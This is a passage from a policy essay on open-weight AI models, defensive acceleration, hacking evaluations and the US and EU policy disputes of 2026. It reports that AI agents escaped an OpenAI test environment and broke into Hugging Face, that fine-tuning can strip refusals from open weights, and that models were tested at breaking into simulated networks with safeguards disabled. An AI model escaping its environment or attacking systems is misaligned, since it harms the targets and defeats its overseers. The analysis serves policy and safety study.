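Others would reduce the need for control by making attacks less damaging. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software mathematically proved correct. He reasoned that when people can easily defend themselves, they can live together freely without needing a ruler to prevent war.

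Buterin doubts that this will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he supported stronger liability and, if the danger became urgent, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one company running while shutting down its rivals. That answers the complaint about governments picking customers, but the mechanism would still have all the security problems of a kill switch.

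Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They contrast it with non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. They argue that restrictions on models are hard to enforce and make society fragile, because everyone depends on a few companies and has few defences if a model leaks. They prefer measures further downstream. An email provider can block phishing messages no matter who or what wrote them, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order can screen its customers. Their proposals are more specific than Broughel's version of resilience, which relies mainly on society getting richer.

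Defensive work greatly benefits outsiders, so markets tend to supply too little of it, as with the unpatched computer. A libertarian who prefers d/acc to regulation may therefore have to accept public spending. Trump's June order took a small step in that direction. It created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and it directed officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.

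The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses the term "radical optionality" for measures that keep governments able to act later without slowing innovation much now. The idea applies Arrow and Fisher's concept of option value to the state. Libertarians who distrust the state will ask what stops a government from using the option too soon, which is a reason to write down the limits on its powers at the same time as the powers themselves.

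Resilience and restriction can also depend on each other. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because it controlled who used the model. A delay helps only if the defenders use it. The June order allows a delay of up to 30 days, but the organisations that WannaCry infected in 2017 had failed to install a free patch for 59 days.

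## Open-weight AI models: what the measurements and the policy dispute show

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the control that Anthropic kept over Mythos. The developer can't recall the copies, see how people use them or correct faults found later. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with the weights can undo the refusals with fairly little extra training. The filters and account bans that protect an online service aren't part of the weights.

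In return, users get a model they can inspect and that nobody can take away. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, needs published weights for some of its safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists other benefits: users can keep their data away from the developer, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for the computing.

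Competition is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as Chinese ones, according to a congressional inquiry described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August 2026, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines, so it may be too low.

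Open weights also let people defend themselves without relying on one supplier. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. Closed developers can also offer verified defenders a less restricted model, as OpenAI does, but a company that hasn't enrolled before an attack may not have time to do so during one.

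### What a release adds

Much of what an open model can tell a criminal is also in a library or available from an older model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that policymakers should therefore look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. They proposed six steps for assessing it. For a criminal with little skill who wants to take over a small company's network and demand a ransom, the steps would go roughly like this:

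1. Define the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Here it is one person with a few thousand dollars.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Ransomware gangs already rent out their tools, and this person could also try to trick a closed model into helping.
3. Establish the existing defences. Small companies can install patches, keep backups and buy software that detects intruders, though many don't.
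4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds. Ideally, researchers would compare similar attackers with and without it.
5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves against the addition. The company's security contractor can use the same model to find the holes first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether a test network resembles a real one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked earlier misuse studies against these steps and found most of them incomplete. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, showed that a model gave worrying answers but not that a search engine would have failed to give them. For the network attack, there was little evidence on the fourth step in 2024. By the end of 2026 there was a fair amount, though most of it came from models working alone on simulated networks. There was very little evidence on how much an open model helps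 a human criminal.

The framework can understate cumulative risk when developers apply it to one release at a time. The previous open model becomes part of the baseline, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the risk after the tenth is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, or with what the risk would be if the last few models had stayed closed.

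The US government used much the same reasoning in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act. That was sensible at the time, but open models have since become much more capable. The leading ones also now come mostly from China, where US rules on publication don't apply.

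### Building safety into the weights

Testing a model with its safeguards intact reveals little about the risks of releasing its weights, because attackers can remove the safeguards. To address this problem, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could before the company released it and a smaller version in August 2025. As they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they trained the larger model further on problems relevant to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges.

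They then compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3. They were slightly better at biology than existing open models, but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

This was the right kind of test because it measured what a skilled attacker might produce after release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison soon went out of date. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, scores 148.2. Less than six months after the study, then, an open model had about the same general ability as o3. The index doesn't measure skill at making weapons,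 so Kimi K2.5 may still be less dangerous than o3, but OpenAI's comparison with o3 no longer offered much reassurance about open models in general.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword list flagged documents, which a program then classified. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

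The filtered models did about as well as the others at unrelated tasks but showed much less knowledge of biological threats. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly 2,000 books. Earlier safeguards, added after training, failed more than ten times sooner.

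This is encouraging because a developer can take the precaution once, without monitoring anyone who downloads the model. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. The models in the study were also small. And the method is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

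### Novices in a laboratory

Making a virus also takes manual skill, and the best evidence on whether AI can supply it is a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

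Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

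These results count against the claim that chatbots of that time could turn novices into virologists. They are weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all, because only nine people finished and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Since the participants used leading models, the open models of mid-2025 would probably have helped no more. But open models have since overtaken many of that period's closed models on general benchmarks, so the trial doesn't show whether current open models are safe.

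The International AI Safety Report 2026 also covered more specialised software, such as programs that design proteins. It cited a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards and that many of the most capable tools with a high potential for misuse were fully open source. Rules that cover only chatbots would not apply to these tools.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that attackers will have a lasting advantage in biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against one takes years even if all goes well. The trial doesn't show that any model can do this. But if he is right about how long defense takes, a few months' warning would help much less against a virus than against malicious software, which a company can sometimes block overnight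 with a patch.

### How long defenders have

Defenders have time to prepare between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight one. The International AI Safety Report put this lag at less than a year. Epoch AI tried to measure it more precisely for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

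That method is fairly generous to open models, because it counts them as caught up if they come out ahead in at least 5% of the statistical resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI says its figure may also be too low because closed developers don't release everything they have, and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps from being tuned to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

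AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that normally require ten years' experience. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
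|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | Leading releases | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

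The lag grew slightly in general ability and shrank in hacking. These findings are compatible because the two organisations measured different skills over different periods. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

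In April, Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about three months later, in mid-July, and subsequently released its weights. British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3 completed the same simulation in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

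Kimi K3 did so much less reliably than the best closed models. NIST, whose AI centre took part in the evaluation, reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. It was also worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading US models averaged about 76% and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

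One success in ten tries is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker can try many companies, so even a low rate could matter. But the evaluators gave the model a way into the network, and nobody was watching for intruders. Kimi K3 is also the largest open-weight model so far, much too big for an ordinary home computer. Many users will have to rent hardware, which gives hosting companies some chance to notice abuse.

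Other tests in late 2026 put open models closer to the leaders:

- The testing company Vals gave models simulated company networks to break into. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted model for trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with a closed OpenAI model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.
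- The Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported.
- The security company Tenzai won a three-month contest to find flaws in the real networks of banks, airlines and other organisations. It used Z.ai's open models, according to Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*.

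These tests suggest that an open model inside a well-designed system can do a lot of routine security work cheaply. They don't show that open models have caught up with closed ones on the hardest tasks. A Security, for example, compared open models with GPT-5.6 Sol and some cheaper models, but not with the strongest closed ones.

AISI built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

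AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and the network had no human defenders. A mistake in the setup also made the attack easier than AISI intended. If open models match this step as quickly as they matched earlier ones, one will be able to carry out the attack in the first half of 2027, and its users will be able to switch off the safeguards themselves. Defenders would then have had at least four months to prepare, about twice as long as computer owners had to install the patch before WannaCry. That time is most useful to organisations that closed developers admit to their programmes, because those outside, such as a small hospital, may get a comparable tool only when attackers do.

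### Harm traced to open models

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under UK law. Offenders used openly available software, which they could adapt and run at home without anybody seeing what they made. The children in such pictures are clearly third parties, so the harm to them is an externality, which the law can partly address by prosecuting offenders.

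Criminals and states have also tried open language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that attackers had sent to Ukrainian officials. It used one of Alibaba's open-weight models to write its commands as it ran. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Hugging Face hosted the copy of the model that the malware used, so in this case a company could have cut off access.

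No public investigation has traced mass deaths or a major infrastructure failure to an open-weight model. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers of closed models can search their records for abuse and announce what they find, while nobody has such records for a model on a private computer. Lists of known incidents will therefore tend to make open models look safer than they are. Closed models have the problem too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

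### The dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 set off the political argument in July 2026 because it came close to the best US models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was already considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose a ban on foreign models, arguing that it would leave the market to a few giant companies.

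Two days later, 25 companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, according to The State of AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz were among those that signed it. The signatories argued that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their own data and let more people find and fix flaws. They asked for public spending on computing and shared datasets, and warned against early restrictions. On distillation, they wanted remedies that targeted theft without restricting ordinary methods of improving a model. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a passage that places the practice in open source's tradition of building on existing technology.

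OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* later counted 77 organisations. OpenAI's signature was surprising because a few days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as pressing for more scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned that this scrutiny could become regulatory capture.

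Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also thought that banning US companies from using Chinese models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals.

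The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. If the report is right, OpenAI publicly signed a letter against restrictions while privately asking for them. Anthropic's position is less clear, because a company can oppose a general ban on open weights and still want limits on Chinese laboratories. Both companies lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. The signatories have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, and Microsoft and Google rent out access to open ones, but neither side's interests show whether the models are dangerous.

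The same report said the White House preferred banning particular models on security grounds to banning the whole category. In August officials softened their position and left open-weight models out of the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) noted that open models might be reviewed later if their abilities increased sharply. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that Chinese open models were also exempt and that officials said they were not preparing a ban.

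The exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because it excludes the models that nobody can withdraw after release, while the government still examines those that a company could withdraw the next day. Officials could reply that an open model usually arrives months after a closed one of similar ability, so they already know roughly what it can do. That is reasonable while the lag lasts, but officials still wouldn't know whether a particular developer filtered its training data or how easily users can remove the safeguards. A voluntary American review would also have little influence over a laboratory in Beijing.

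In November two Republican-led House committees published the results of their inquiry into Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and the companies said they had chosen the models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren found the committees vague about specific dangers. They warned that ordinary security tests might miss hidden problems, but he pointed out that this is true of any AI system. He worried more about dependence on China and wanted the United States to support its own open models.

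The administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It had not restricted the models themselves. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported an appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which argued that open-weight models lower costs and bring other benefits in every sector of industry. Its members have money at stake, because many software companies build on these models. Democrats had won both houses of Congress a month earlier, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

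### What a restriction could reach

A ban on Chinese models would mainly affect businesses that obey the law. Airbnb would stop using Qwen, Alibaba's model, but a criminal who already had a copy would keep it. Defenders would also lose a tool that attackers could still use. The ban might reduce dependence on China, but it would do almost nothing to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is the strongest reason to restrict open weights.

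The legal powers also fit the problem poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, and says this would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. That probably overstates the effect, because the list restricts what people may send to a listed company and doesn't obviously stop anyone from downloading a file the company has already published. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding payments and other dealings. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials". Judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a court might apply it to published weights.

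Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones come before a model is published, when a government can limit the chips a laboratory buys or rents, and closed developers can try to detect customers who are copying their models.

Even these controls allow enough computing power to train an open model like Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which 750 H100s could perform in a little over seven months on the earlier assumptions about chip speed. A foreign customer just below the threshold of the November rule on remote access could thus train a similar model, though not quickly, and with few chips left for the experiments that precede a final training run. The rule can therefore extend the defenders' head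 start only for a limited time.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act treats open models in almost the opposite way to the American review. It exempts them from some duties, but removes most of that exemption once they become powerful.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its architecture, are exempt from both duties, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for permission. This excludes Meta's Llama licences and may exclude custom licences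 such as Kimi K3's, depending on their terms.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Whether or not the weights are open, developers must test these models, assess and reduce the dangers, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, above the act's threshold of 10^25.

This division fits the externality argument well, because it reduces paperwork for hobbyists and small laboratories while requiring developers to examine a model before release if it might do enormous harm. It also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, although fining a Chinese laboratory with no European business would be difficult.

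However, the threshold is too high for some recent models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the European limit. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5, which may have taken about eleven times as much computing, though Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, which offers a remedy if it acts before the developer publishes the model.
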